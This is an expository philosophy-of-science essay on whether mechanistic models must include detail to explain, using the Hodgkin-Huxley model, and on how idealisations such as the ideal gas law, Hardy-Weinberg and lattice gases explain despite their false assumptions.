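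In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that any mathematical model in neuroscience must plausibly map onto a mechanism to explain a phenomenon rather than redescribe it. Its variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among them must correspond to causal relations.

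One of their test cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, find that at some speed the fingers switch to moving in step. If $\phi$ is the lag between the fingers, the model's basic equation is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Alternation ($\phi = \pi$) is stable when $b/a$ is above 1/4. As the fingers speed up, the ratio falls, and below 1/4 only moving in step is stable. The model predicts the switch, but $a$ and $b$ don't stand for anything in the brain, nerves or muscles, so Kaplan and Craver deny that it explains the fingers' behavior.

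What their requirement implies for the Hodgkin-Huxley model is less obvious, since the voltage and the ionic currents are real features of an axon even if $n$, $m$ and $h$ are only fitted curves. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, say that the requirement is weaker than critics assume. A model has to reveal *some* details of the mechanism, which excludes only black boxes that connect inputs to outputs. The Hodgkin-Huxley model meets that standard because it divides the current into sodium and potassium flows and shows how they combine.

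Siegel and Craver also give an example of how an equation can explain one thing but not another. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain this, because we can use it to work out how the gas would have behaved at another temperature. But the law can't explain why gases obey it, which requires an account of their molecules. Similarly, the equation for $n$ helps to explain why an axon's voltage falls back after a spike, but not why the potassium conductance depends on voltage in the way the equation describes.

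### Leaving the channels out

Levy argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that calling the Hodgkin-Huxley model a sketch misses its main accomplishment. He separates the question of how a single channel opens, which the model hardly addresses, from the question of how the behaviour of many channels adds up to a spike in a whole cell, which he thinks it answers very well.

The answer needs only a few facts about the channels. Each channel admits one kind of ion, is either open or shut, and opens with a probability that depends on the voltage but not on other channels. A single channel opens and shuts at random, but the proportion open among a large number of channels is almost predictable. If each of 100 channels is open half the time, the proportion open at any moment typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points. With a million channels, the typical difference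 is 0.05 percentage points. The conductance of the whole membrane therefore follows a smooth curve, and $n^4$ is the proportion of potassium channels that are open.

Levy thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley held this picture tentatively and had some evidence for it. They had tested the rival idea that carrier molecules take sodium across the membrane. Charged carriers would have produced an outward current before the inward one, but the recordings showed none. They also found that warming the membrane greatly speeds up the rise in sodium conductance but has little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if heat makes gates move faster without adding more gates. Decades later, Sigworth and Neher recorded from single sodium channels and saw currents that jumped between levels. The sum of several hundred such recordings looked like the smooth current of a whole cell. This confirmed the picture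 without anyone needing to know what a channel looks like inside.

Hodgkin's own recollection casts some doubt on the claim that the model deliberately abstracts from channels. He said in 1992 that he and Huxley had begun by hoping to find the molecular mechanism and had gradually given up. Levy replies that the final model had a different aim, and that one can abstract from an unavailable detail as well as from a known one. This reply is a little strained as history, but that matters little. If the missing detail makes no difference to the answer, the answer is no worse just because Hodgkin and Huxley would have liked to include it.

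Levy and William Bechtel have extended the point to other mechanisms. An explanation can show how a system's organisation produces its behaviour by describing which parts affect which, while leaving out most details of the parts themselves. In some gene circuits, for instance, one gene switches on a second, and a third responds only when both are active. Because the second gene's product takes time to build up, the circuit doesn't respond to brief signals, whichever genes it contains.

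Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a bolder case, in which the explanation may not concern a mechanism at all. Neurons in many brain areas and species carry out an operation called normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by the combined input of a pool of cells. In a simple form,

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j}$$

where $D_i$ is the input to cell $i$ and $\sigma$ is a constant. With illustrative figures, if $\sigma$ is 10, one cell's input is 30 and the pool's is 90, the response is 0.30. Double every input and it is only 0.32. The cell thus signals how its input compares with that of its neighbours, and doesn't use up its limited range of firing rates on overall changes in strength. Different cellular processes seem to do the dividing in different places. Chirimuuta argues that if we ask why neurons should behave in this way, the answer concerns efficient coding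 of information, and a description of ion channels would add nothing to it.

Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, objects that such a computation specifies what needs explaining but does not explain it. He is right if the question is how the cells carry out the division. But the efficiency of the code is a reason for the division and doesn't just redescribe it, though someone would still have to show that evolution or learning favoured efficient codes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open how closely such explanations must match what is known about how the brain implements the computation.

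### "The more details, the better"

Levy and Chirimuuta, among others, took the mechanists to hold that adding detail about a mechanism always improves an explanation, and they had some reason to. Craver had written that complete explanations represent all and only the relevant portions of the causal structure of the world. A sketch of a mechanism gets better as scientists fill its gaps. Each part of a mechanism works because of its own parts, so a description that treats a part as a unit always has a gap to fill. It seems to follow that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is worse than one that includes the structure of the ion channels, which is worse than one that includes every atom. Kaplan even gave "the more detail, the better" as a principle of computational neuroscience.

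That conclusion would be hard to accept, because it conflicts with what scientists do and would make a brain simulation better simply for being bigger. Miłkowski compares two brain simulations. The Blue Brain project simulates part of the cortex of a 14-day-old rat in great biological detail, but does not try to reproduce intelligent behaviour. Spaun, from Chris Eliasmith's laboratory, has 2.5 million simulated neurons, leaves out the molecules, and performs eight different tasks. Miłkowski argues that we can't assess how complete either explanation is until we know what it is supposed to explain. A simulation can also run even though the explanation is incomplete, because programmers have to supply a value for everything the program needs, including things nobody has measured.

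Craver denies having held the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that he had already allowed in his 2006 paper that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons for leaving things out. This doesn't quite meet Levy's objection that the model gains something *as an explanation* by omitting the channels. If the reasons for leaving things out are only practical, the complete description is still the ideal.

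In a fuller reply in 2020, Craver and Kaplan replaced "more details" with "more *relevant* details". They treat the thing to be explained as a contrast, and relevance depends on that contrast. On their view, an explanation is complete if it includes all the factors relevant to the contrast and no others, and a model that includes more of these factors is better, other things being equal. They accepted that abstraction makes models easier to use and to apply widely, but counted these as virtues of another kind. They also distinguished a single model from everything scientists know about a phenomenon, since each relevant discovery adds to that knowledge even if no one model contains it all.

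The reply correctly excludes irrelevant detail. In Miłkowski's example, an explanation of how a mousetrap works needn't mention who manufactured its metal parts, because a different manufacturer would not have changed what happened to the mouse. The reply also removes much of the disagreement over Hodgkin and Huxley. The fast rise in sodium conductance is relevant to why the axon fired rather than staying at rest, while the structure of the channel is relevant to why the conductance rose rather than staying the same.

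Levy had anticipated this reconciliation and doubted that it was fruitful, because one can always redescribe afterwards what a model was meant to explain. He wanted to know whether omitting detail itself improves an explanation. As with the peg, the omission does show what makes no difference, but Craver and Kaplan could add that information to a model that also describes the channels.

### How a contrast fixes what is relevant

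The new standard needs a test of relevance, but the test mechanists already had does not involve contrasts. Craver had proposed that something is a working part of a mechanism if changing it would change the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon would change it. Sodium and potassium channels both pass this test for the action potential, but the test doesn't show which of them helps explain why a spike lasts one millisecond rather than two.

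Treating the phenomenon itself as a contrast is also odd. The axon would then contain one mechanism for firing rather than resting and another for firing briefly rather than at length, although it has only one membrane and one set of channels. A simpler view is that there is one phenomenon with one mechanism, and the contrast determines which features of the mechanism to cite.

One proposal for selecting details is to compare the actual mechanism with the one that would have produced the alternative. The relevant details are the changes that would turn the first into the second. Levy's paper contains a useful example, the Connor-Stevens model, which is based on neurons from gastropods (the group that includes snails). It has the same general form as the Hodgkin-Huxley model but adds a second potassium current. With this current, a neuron near its threshold can fire slowly, whereas without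 it the firing rate jumps. By this method, an explanation of why the rate rises smoothly rather than jumping would include the added current and omit the sodium and leak currents, which both models have.

Comparing a mechanism with a second one can show which details an explanation needs, but the question often doesn't specify the second one. A firing axon could be compared with one that doesn't fire because there is choline in the water instead of sodium, because a drug has blocked its channels, or because the stimulus was 5 millivolts instead of 10. Each comparison yields a different list of changes. We could choose the alternative that needs the fewest changes, but the count depends on how we divide the mechanism into parts, since replacing one channel also replaces thousands of atoms.

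### Why stop at molecules

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) examines which parts an explanation should describe by comparing four accounts of why a neuron releases chemical signals when it receives them. The textbook account describes channels opening in sequence along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. The second account replaces one step with a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies that step, and so mistakes a side effect for a cause. The third divides the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The fourth describes the movements of all the atoms.

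The last two accounts are true, and both describe organised parts that affect each other. Mechanists agree that these accounts are poor explanations, but Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have not given a rule that excludes them. Some say that an explanation should go exactly one level down from the phenomenon. But they usually define a lower level as the parts of whatever is on the level above, and a quarter of a neuron is a part of a neuron, so this rule would allow an explanation of a neuron's behaviour in terms of its quarters.

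Restricting explanations to relevant details doesn't exclude atoms either. Rearranging a channel's atoms can stop it from opening, so the atoms and the electrons that hold them together are relevant to why the axon fired rather than resting. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, a complete explanation would apparently have to include them. Mechanists have sometimes answered that each field settles on its own lowest level. This is true of neuroscientists, who seldom mention quantum mechanics, but it doesn't give a reason for stopping at that level.

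Woodward's conditional irrelevance gives mechanists a reason to leave quantum mechanics out of an explanation of the spike. Once we fix when each channel opens and how much current it passes, no further change to its atoms affects the spike. But mechanists who adopt this rule must also apply it to the structure of the channels, which makes no further difference to the spike once we fix how the membrane's conductances depend on voltage and time. By this rule, Hodgkin and Huxley could stop where they did, at least if what they were explaining was how the voltage changes over time. Craver can still say that they left the conductance changes unexplained, which they admitted themselves, but not that their model fell short as an explanation of the spike.

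Siegel and Craver list the choice of level among the problems that mechanists and interventionists still have to solve, and think the two groups should work on it together. A single lowest level for all of neuroscience seems unlikely, because different questions about the same channel require different amounts of detail. After a spike, an axon is harder to excite because its potassium conductance is still high and its sodium conductance is partly switched off, and no chemistry is needed to see why that raises the threshold. But explaining why potassium channels let potassium through far more easily than sodium, although sodium ions are smaller, requires describing atoms. The usual explanation is that oxygen atoms lining the narrowest part of the pore are the right distance apart to replace the water around a potassium ion, but too far apart to do the same for sodium.

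## What false assumptions do in an explanation

Hodgkin and Huxley left the structure of the channels out of their model, but they did not misdescribe it. Other explanations rely on false assumptions. Physicists usually explain why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure by assuming that its molecules have no size and exert no forces on each other. Both assumptions are false of every gas, yet the explanation seems good.

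### An ideal gas and carbon dioxide

The explanation uses the ideal gas law. For one mole of gas, about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, the law is

$$PV = RT$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $T$ the temperature above absolute zero and $R$ a constant, which is 0.08206 if we measure volume in litres and pressure in atmospheres. One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K (27°C) in a 1-litre container should therefore have a pressure of 0.08206 × 300, or 24.6 atmospheres.

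In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation that drops both assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT$$

Here $b$ allows for the room that the molecules take up and $a$ for their attraction to each other. The usual reference values for carbon dioxide, in the same units, are about 3.59 for $a$ and 0.0427 for $b$. In 1 litre this gives

$$P = \frac{24.6}{1 - 0.0427} - \frac{3.59}{1^2} \approx 25.7 - 3.6 = 22.1 \text{ atmospheres}$$

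In 24.6 litres, roughly the space that the gas fills at ordinary atmospheric pressure, the two equations nearly agree:

| Pressure in atmospheres | 1 litre | 24.6 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 24.6 | 1.0007 |
| Change due to the molecules' size | +1.1 | +0.0017 |
| Change due to their attraction | −3.6 | −0.0059 |
| Van der Waals's equation | 22.1 | 0.9965 |

The two false assumptions cause errors in opposite directions. Real molecules take up room, which leaves them less space to move in, so they hit the walls more often than molecules without size would, and this raises the pressure. Attraction lowers the pressure, because neighbouring molecules pull back a molecule approaching the wall. For carbon dioxide at this temperature the attraction matters more, so the ideal gas law overestimates the pressure, by 11% at a volume of 1 litre and by 0.4% at 24.6 litres.

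To see why the gap shrinks, we can rewrite van der Waals's equation as a series:

$$\frac{PV}{RT} = 1 + \frac{b - a/RT}{V} + \frac{b^2}{V^2} + \dots$$

The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. At 300 K the numerator of the next term is −0.103, so the correction is about −10% in 1 litre and −0.4% in 24.6 litres. The correction shrinks because the same molecules have fewer close neighbours when spread through more space, and both false assumptions are about how close neighbours affect each other.

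Van der Waals's equation is an idealisation too, since it treats molecules as hard objects and their attraction as an average pull. Doyle, Egan and colleagues discuss a more accurate equation, the virial expansion, in *Non-Factive Understanding*. It has the same form as the series above, but its terms come from the forces between molecules in pairs, then triplets, and so on. Physicists can make it more accurate by adding terms.

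### Three kinds of idealisation

Scientists have different reasons for assuming something false. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg describes one kind, *Galilean* idealisation, as a falsehood that scientists introduce to make a problem easier to solve, expecting that someone will correct it later. For example, a physicist may begin with a pendulum that swings without air resistance, then add a term for the resistance once she can solve the harder equation.

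*Minimalist* idealisation produces a model that contains only the most important causes. Weisberg's example is the explanation of Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Physicists often explain the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide with each other. They know that this is false but don't plan to add the collisions to the model, because a gas at low pressure behaves as if there were none.

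*Multiple-models* idealisation means using several models that contradict each other, without expecting a single best model to replace them. Nuclear physicists explain why a heavy nucleus can split in two by treating it as a drop of liquid, in which each particle interacts strongly with its neighbours. To explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable, they treat each particle as moving almost independently. The two models can't both be literally true of the same nucleus, but each is useful for a different question.

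The same assumption can be more than one kind of idealisation, depending on why it is made. Assuming that molecules exert no forces is a Galilean idealisation if a student does it because she has not yet learned van der Waals's equation. It is a minimalist idealisation if a physicist who knows that equation does it to show that the forces hardly matter in a thin gas.

### Removing false assumptions step by step

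Ernan McMullin (1985) thought that scientists could justify Galilean idealisation by removing the false assumptions. According to Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018), McMullin required that scientists be able, at least in principle, to correct an idealised model as their knowledge improved. If the corrected model gives much the same result, the original was roughly right about the features that matter. McMullin also saw this as evidence for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. If a model is roughly right, we would expect corrections based on real features of the system to improve it.

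Carbon dioxide fits this account well, since van der Waals added terms for two real features of molecules and got a better equation. But each correction need not improve the prediction on its own. Correcting only for the molecules' size raises the predicted pressure in 1 litre from 24.6 to 25.7 atmospheres, further from 22.1 than before. Someone who judged each correction by whether it improved the prediction would have rejected this one, even though molecules do take up space.

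False assumptions can also seem harmless only because their errors cancel. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed in 2002 that idealisations are harmless if correcting them would make little difference to the predicted effect. At about 1,026 K, van der Waals's corrections to two of the ideal gas law's assumptions almost cancel for carbon dioxide, and the law agrees with his equation to within 0.2% even when one mole occupies 1 litre. Yet each correction by itself changes the pressure by more than 4%. We therefore have to correct the assumptions separately as well as together to know whether both are harmless.

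Knuuttila and Morgan argue in *Deidealization* that removing idealisations is rarely as simple as reversing the steps that introduced them. Scientists may have to put a model's parts back together differently, reformulate its mathematics, make its concepts more concrete or fit it to a particular situation. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept that the usual account of removal is too demanding but think scientists can still check idealisations in less complete ways.

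One such check is to replace one false assumption with another. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that when models with different simplifications give similar results, the results probably don't depend on any of the simplifications. Doyle and colleagues mention the Redlich-Kwong equation, which represents the attraction between molecules differently from van der Waals's equation. With constants calculated from carbon dioxide's critical temperature and pressure, it gives a pressure of about 21.8 atmospheres in 1 litre, compared with van der Waals's 22.1. In 24.6 litres the two differ by less than 0.1%, so the choice between them hardly matters at that volume.

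However, McMullin's account doesn't explain why physicists who know the better equations still use the ideal gas law. If the only justification for a false assumption is that we can remove it, we should presumably remove it when we can. In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne objects more generally to accounts that allow only "harmless" idealisations to explain, and argues that other idealisations can also explain.

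### False only about what makes no difference

Strevens gives a reason to keep some false assumptions permanently. His elimination procedure removes from an explanation every factor that made no difference to what is being explained. On his view, an idealised model combines the remaining factors with false statements about some of the removed ones. A scientist shows that a removed factor is irrelevant by giving it an extreme value, such as zero or infinity. This gives the idealised explanation an advantage over one that merely omits the factor.

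This view also affects how we should interpret false assumptions. Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* compares idealisations to the statement that Brazil is triangular, which nobody takes to be exact. His example is four competing petrol stations at one corner that almost always charge the same price. Economists explain this by assuming that drivers can find out each price at no cost, always prefer to pay less and think all petrol equally good. Under these assumptions, a station that charged more than the others would lose all its customers.

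None of these assumptions is exactly true, but on Strevens's view the economist is only claiming that the cost of finding out prices is close to zero. How close it has to be depends on what we are explaining. Weatherson points out that the stations put up large signs because finding out prices does cost drivers something. We can treat the cost as zero when explaining why the prices are equal, but not when explaining the signs.

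The assumption that gas molecules never collide is a good test of Strevens's proposal, because we can work out what the collisions do. Suppose that a molecule of mass $m$ moves back and forth along a box of length $L$ at speed $v_x$. It hits the same wall every $2L/v_x$ seconds, and each time its momentum changes by $2mv_x$, so its average force on the wall is $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up the forces from $N$ molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

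$$P = \frac{N m\, \overline{v_x^2}}{V}$$

where the bar means the average over all the molecules. At a fixed temperature this average is constant, so halving the volume doubles the pressure, which is Boyle's law.

In air at ordinary pressure, a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so hardly any molecules cross the box without colliding, as the calculation assumes they do. When two identical molecules collide head-on, they exchange velocities, and each then hits the wall as the other would have. Glancing collisions change velocities in more complicated ways, but once the gas has reached equilibrium, as many molecules gain any particular velocity as lose it. The force on the wall is therefore the same as if the molecules had passed through each other. So Strevens's proposal seems right about the collisions and Boyle's law, with two qualifications.

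The derivation assumes that the gas is in equilibrium, and collisions help it get there. Doyle and colleagues note that a gas without any interactions would not reach equilibrium, so it would not have a well-defined pressure and temperature. If we fired molecules into a box in parallel lines, and they bounced perfectly off two opposite walls without hitting each other, they would never press on the other four. Collisions may therefore be essential to explaining how a gas reached equilibrium, even though they are irrelevant to why a gas in equilibrium obeys Boyle's law.

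Molecules that collide must also have some size, and when our mole of carbon dioxide is held in 1 litre, the size of its molecules raises the pressure by more than 4%. The blog post *Idealisations in Economics* avoids this problem by taking Boyle's law to mean that pressure times volume is *roughly* constant. For our mole of carbon dioxide, that product falls from 24.5 to 22.1 as the volume goes from 24.6 litres to 1 litre. The molecules' size and attraction make no difference if we want to explain why the product stays within 15% of its usual value, but they are the reason it falls by 10%.

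The assumption that gas molecules don't collide is useless for explaining some other things, such as how slowly a smell spreads. Air molecules move at several hundred metres per second, so without collisions the smell of perfume would cross a room in about a hundredth of a second. It takes far longer because the molecules keep knocking each other off course, so an explanation has to include the collisions.

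### Whether a model divides into true and false parts

Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, count McMullin, Strevens and Weisberg among the philosophers who hold that models explain by representing the systems they are about. In Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, the target is what he calls the "decompositional strategy", which he finds in Strevens and Weisberg, among many others. Rice argues that it depends on three assumptions:

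- We can separate the features of the real system that matter to the explanandum from those that don't.
- We can separate what the accurate parts of the model contribute from what its inaccurate parts contribute.
- In a successful model, the accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only features that don't.

Rice sees no good reason to accept the claim about real systems, but he doesn't argue against it. His objections concern the model and how it corresponds to the world. He allows that some models may divide as the strategy requires, but thinks many of the best ones do not.

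Rice's first example is the ideal gas, and he lists six assumptions behind it: the gas consists of very many identical molecules in random motion, they take up no space, their velocities are statistically independent, they exert no forces on each other, they bounce perfectly off the walls (or never hit them), and they obey Newton's mechanics. He thinks there is no real answer to what the ideal gas law would look like without these idealisations, or to which part of it accurately describes real gases, because the assumptions allow physicists to apply the statistical methods that the explanation requires. The false assumptions therefore affect everything in the model, which is why Rice calls it a "holistic" distortion.

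But physicists can answer at least the first of these questions. To calculate the pressure of a gas, they use the partition function $Z$, a sum over all the states that the gas could be in, with less weight for states of higher energy. For a gas that obeys Newton's mechanics, this function is the product of two factors:

$$Z = K(T) \times Q(V,T), \qquad P = kT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV}$$

where $k$ is a constant, $K$ depends on how the molecules move, and $Q$ depends on where they are and what forces they exert on each other. If the molecules have no size and exert no forces, $Q$ is $V^N$ and the pressure is $NkT/V$, which is the ideal gas law. If we put size and forces back, $Q$ becomes very complicated but $K$ doesn't change. The result is the virial expansion, and its first term is the ideal gas law.

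In this case, we can separate the contribution of the false assumptions from the rest. Rice also says that forces between molecules give real gases a different range of speeds from an ideal gas. This is not true of a gas that obeys Newton's mechanics and has reached equilibrium, because its range of speeds depends only on $K$. We also do not need all six of Rice's assumptions. Doyle and colleagues point out that the ideal gas law follows whether we treat each molecule by Newton's mechanics or by quantum mechanics.

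Doyle and colleagues object to this use of the virial expansion. They say that deriving the ideal gas law from it requires another idealisation, in which the volume and the number of molecules both become infinite while the density stays the same. But the later terms become small because the density is low, not because the gas is infinite. In a finite volume of 24.6 litres, for instance, no correction in van der Waals's series is larger than about 0.4%.

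Rice's objection is stronger for dense systems, where the corrections are no longer small and each molecule's behaviour depends heavily on the others. Doyle and colleagues give the example of liquid helium, which flows without friction below 2.17 K. A model that treats the liquid as a gas of atoms exerting no forces on each other predicts a change of state at 3.3 K. Doyle and colleagues credit this model with predicting the frictionless phase. But according to the physicist Lev Landau's standard theory, such a gas would not flow without friction, because even slow motion past an obstacle would disturb it. The forces the model leaves out are therefore essential to the frictionless flow, though perhaps not to the existence of a change of state.

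### When the distorted factors do make a difference

Rice's other main objection is that many idealisations distort features that do matter. He illustrates it with the Hardy-Weinberg model from genetics. Suppose that a gene has two versions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, which make up fractions $p$ and $q$ of the copies in a population. The model says that in every later generation the proportions of individuals with two copies of $A_1$, one of each, and two copies of $A_2$ will be

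$$p^2, \quad 2pq, \quad q^2$$

If $p$ is 0.7, for example, the proportions are 49%, 42% and 9%. The model assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. Rice objects that drift, the chance change in gene frequencies, affects every real population, so assuming an infinite population distorts a factor that makes a difference. He adds that the model's mathematics would not apply without that assumption.

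Drift affects real populations, but it doesn't matter to everything geneticists want to explain. The mathematician G. H. Hardy published his version of the model in 1908 in response to the suggestion that a dominant trait should spread until three-quarters of the population had it. He answered that inheritance with random mating does not by itself make either version of a gene more common, which can be explained without drift.

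Geneticists can also calculate how much the assumption of an infinite population matters. With $N$ breeding individuals, the typical chance change in $p$ over one generation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{pq}{2N}}$$

When one version of a gene has a frequency $p$ of 0.7, drift typically changes that frequency in one generation by about 0.3 percentage points in a population of 10,000 and 4.6 points in a population of 50. So the mathematics still works for a finite population, and the infinite population stands for one large enough for drift to be negligible. Over thousands of generations, the small changes can add up until one version of the gene disappears, and a model without drift can't explain that.

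A factor can also make a difference even though its exact size doesn't. Weatherson describes auctions for the right to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms that held rights next to the area on offer made large profits on average, while other bidders roughly broke even. The economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter explained this with a game in which the neighbouring firm knows the area's exact value, $x$, and an outside firm knows only that $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium the neighbour bids $x/2$ and the outsider bids a random amount between 0 and 1/2.

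An outsider who bids $y$ wins only if the area is worth less than $2y$. The areas it wins are worth $y$ on average, which is what it pays, so its average profit is zero. The neighbour wins with probability $x$ and then gains $x/2$, so its average profit is $x^2/2$. No real firm knows quite as much as this neighbour or as little as this outsider. The model exaggerates the difference in knowledge that explains the result, but as Weatherson says, making that difference more realistic would hardly change the result.

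This gives Strevens a good reply to many of Rice's examples, since an idealisation can exaggerate a relevant factor without changing it in a way that matters. Potochnik is more permissive. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she argues that idealising a factor that makes a difference can also improve understanding, if the factor is unimportant to what the researchers currently want to know. An engineer might ignore the forces between gas molecules, even though they affect the pressure she measures, because an error of 10% doesn't matter for her purposes.

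The hardest example for Strevens is the *thermodynamic limit*, in which physicists treat a system as having infinitely many particles to explain phase transitions, such as boiling or a metal becoming magnetic. Physicists usually define a phase transition as a mathematically sharp change in a system's properties. In standard models of magnets, the partition function of a finite system is a sum of finitely many smooth terms, so the properties we calculate from it also change smoothly. Only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. Rice concludes that the false assumption is essential to the explanation and distorts the process that produces the transition.

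A simplified magnet shows how Strevens could reply. Suppose that its $N$ atoms all point the same way, either up or down, and that a weak magnetic field favours one direction. If $h$ measures the field's effect on each atom relative to the random motion of heat, the average alignment of the atoms is

$$\tanh(Nh)$$

a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1 as the field changes direction. With $h$ at 0.001, the average is 0.1 for 100 atoms and almost exactly 1 for 10,000. With $10^{23}$ atoms, the alignment changes from almost entirely down to almost entirely up over a range of $h$ far too small to measure. The change in a real magnet is thus smooth, strictly speaking, but nobody could tell it from a jump. The infinite number of atoms stands for an extremely large number, just as a cost of zero stood for a very low one.

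Rice can answer that physicists still need the limit to show by renormalisation why magnets and fluids behave alike. Doyle and colleagues note that John Norton and Robert Batterman disagree about whether taking this limit is an idealisation at all. But a calculation can require an assumption that is not one of the explanation's claims about the magnet. Rice himself says that being unable to remove an assumption is conceptually different from being unable to separate its contribution, though he uses the first as a test for the second.

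He is right, however, that physicists don't assume infinitely many particles merely to show that the exact number is irrelevant. They do so because it makes the mathematics work. So Strevens may have explained why this false assumption does no harm, but not why physicists need it.

Rice thinks a model can distort nearly everything about a system and still explain its behaviour if the model and the system belong to the same universality class, a set of physically different systems with the same large-scale behaviour. On this view, an ideal gas could help explain how the pressure of a real gas depends on its temperature, even if the dependence has different causes in the two gases.

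## Models that explain without resembling their targets

Rice developed this idea with fellow philosopher of science Robert Batterman. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that some models, which they call *minimal models*, explain how real systems behave despite looking almost nothing like them. Their main examples are a model of a fluid as particles hopping on a grid and a calculation of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. The term comes from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, who used it to mean a caricature that keeps only the essential physics.

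### A fluid on a grid

Physicists developed the *lattice gas* in the 1980s to simulate fluids on computers. Brosl Hasslacher, one of its inventors, gives the rules of the simplest version in *Discrete Fluids* (1987). Particles sit on the points of a flat triangular grid, where each point has six neighbours. All the particles have the same mass and speed, and each is moving towards a neighbouring point. No two particles at the same point can move in the same direction, so a point holds at most six.

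At each time step, every particle moves to the next point in its direction. Then particles that arrive at the same point may collide. If exactly two meet head-on, both turn by 60 degrees. If exactly three meet at 120 degrees to each other, all three turn by 60 degrees. In every other case, they keep their directions. Each of the six directions at a point is either occupied or empty, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible arrangements, and the collision rules change only five of them.

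These rules never create or destroy a particle. They also conserve momentum, because two particles heading in opposite directions have zero total momentum, and they still head in opposite directions after both turn.

Real molecules don't hop between fixed points, and they move at many different speeds. But if we average the velocities of the particles over large patches of the grid, the result is a smooth flow. At low speeds it obeys the Navier-Stokes equations, which engineers use for water and air:

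$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 u, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity of the flow, $p$ the pressure, $\rho$ the density and $\nu$ the viscosity. In a simulated pipe, the lattice gas flows fastest in the middle and slows towards the walls along a parabola, as a real fluid does. Halfway to the wall, it moves at three-quarters of its top speed. Kadanoff's *On two levels* shows a simulation of the lattice gas flowing past a cylinder beside a photograph of smoke flowing past one in a wind tunnel, and the swirls behind the two cylinders look much alike.

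This works because the equations depend on few details of the fluid. According to Kadanoff, the first equation expresses conservation of momentum and the second conservation of mass, and the lattice gas conserves both. The kind of molecule in a fluid affects only numbers such as the viscosity. *Discrete Fluids* adds that the particles must settle into equilibrium within each small region, and that the flow must vary over distances much longer than a particle travels between collisions.

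The grid also needs the right symmetry. An earlier model by Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau used a square grid and conserved the same quantities, but its fluid did not flow like a real one because it behaved differently in different directions. How a flow carries its own momentum depends partly on the sum of $\cos^4\theta$ over all the directions in which particles can move, where $\theta$ is the angle between each direction and the flow. On a square grid, the sum is 2 if the flow follows a grid line and 1 if it runs diagonally. With six directions, the sum is 2.25 whichever way the fluid flows.

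### Why there are as many males as females

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher gave what is still the standard explanation of equal sex ratios. Suppose a population has 100 females and 50 males, and each female has four offspring. Each of the 400 offspring has one father, so males average eight offspring. Parents can therefore expect twice as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter, and genes that make parents more likely to have sons will spread.

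As males become more common, the advantage of having sons shrinks. With 80 males, each male averages five offspring, and with 100 he averages four, the same as a female. If males outnumbered females, a daughter would produce more grandchildren on average than a son. The population therefore ends up with equal numbers of males and females, whatever ratio it starts with.

The argument holds even if only a few males mate. If only five of the 50 males found a mate, those five would have 80 offspring each and the other 45 none, but the average per male would still be eight. The argument does assume that the tendency to have sons or daughters is partly heritable, and that the genes for it pass through both sexes equally. A gene on the Y chromosome, which only sons inherit, would benefit from extra sons whatever the sex ratio. Males must also compete for mates across the whole population, not just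 with their brothers.

The model makes an assumption about investment too, namely that a son costs his parents as much as a daughter. Suppose instead that a son costs $C_M$ and a daughter $C_F$, and that parents have a fixed amount $R$ to spend. If $M$ males and $F$ females produce $N$ offspring, sons and daughters yield equally many grandchildren when

$$\frac{R}{C_M}\cdot\frac{N}{M} = \frac{R}{C_F}\cdot\frac{N}{F}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M\,C_M = F\,C_F$$

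The population then uses the same total resources to raise each sex. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the 50 males and 100 females we began with are already in equilibrium. Parents with enough resources to raise four daughters can raise only two sons, and they get 16 grandchildren either way.

### Showing that the details do not matter

Most philosophers would say that these models explain because they get the important features right, even if they get everything else wrong. Batterman and Rice call this the "common features" approach, and the philosophers they criticize for it include Strevens, Woodward and Craver. They accept that the lattice gas shares some features with water, but deny that this makes it explanatory. In their view, it explains because we can show why the many differences between it and water are irrelevant.

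They think an explanation of this kind has to show why the common features are necessary for the behaviour, why the remaining details are irrelevant to it, and why such different systems share those features.

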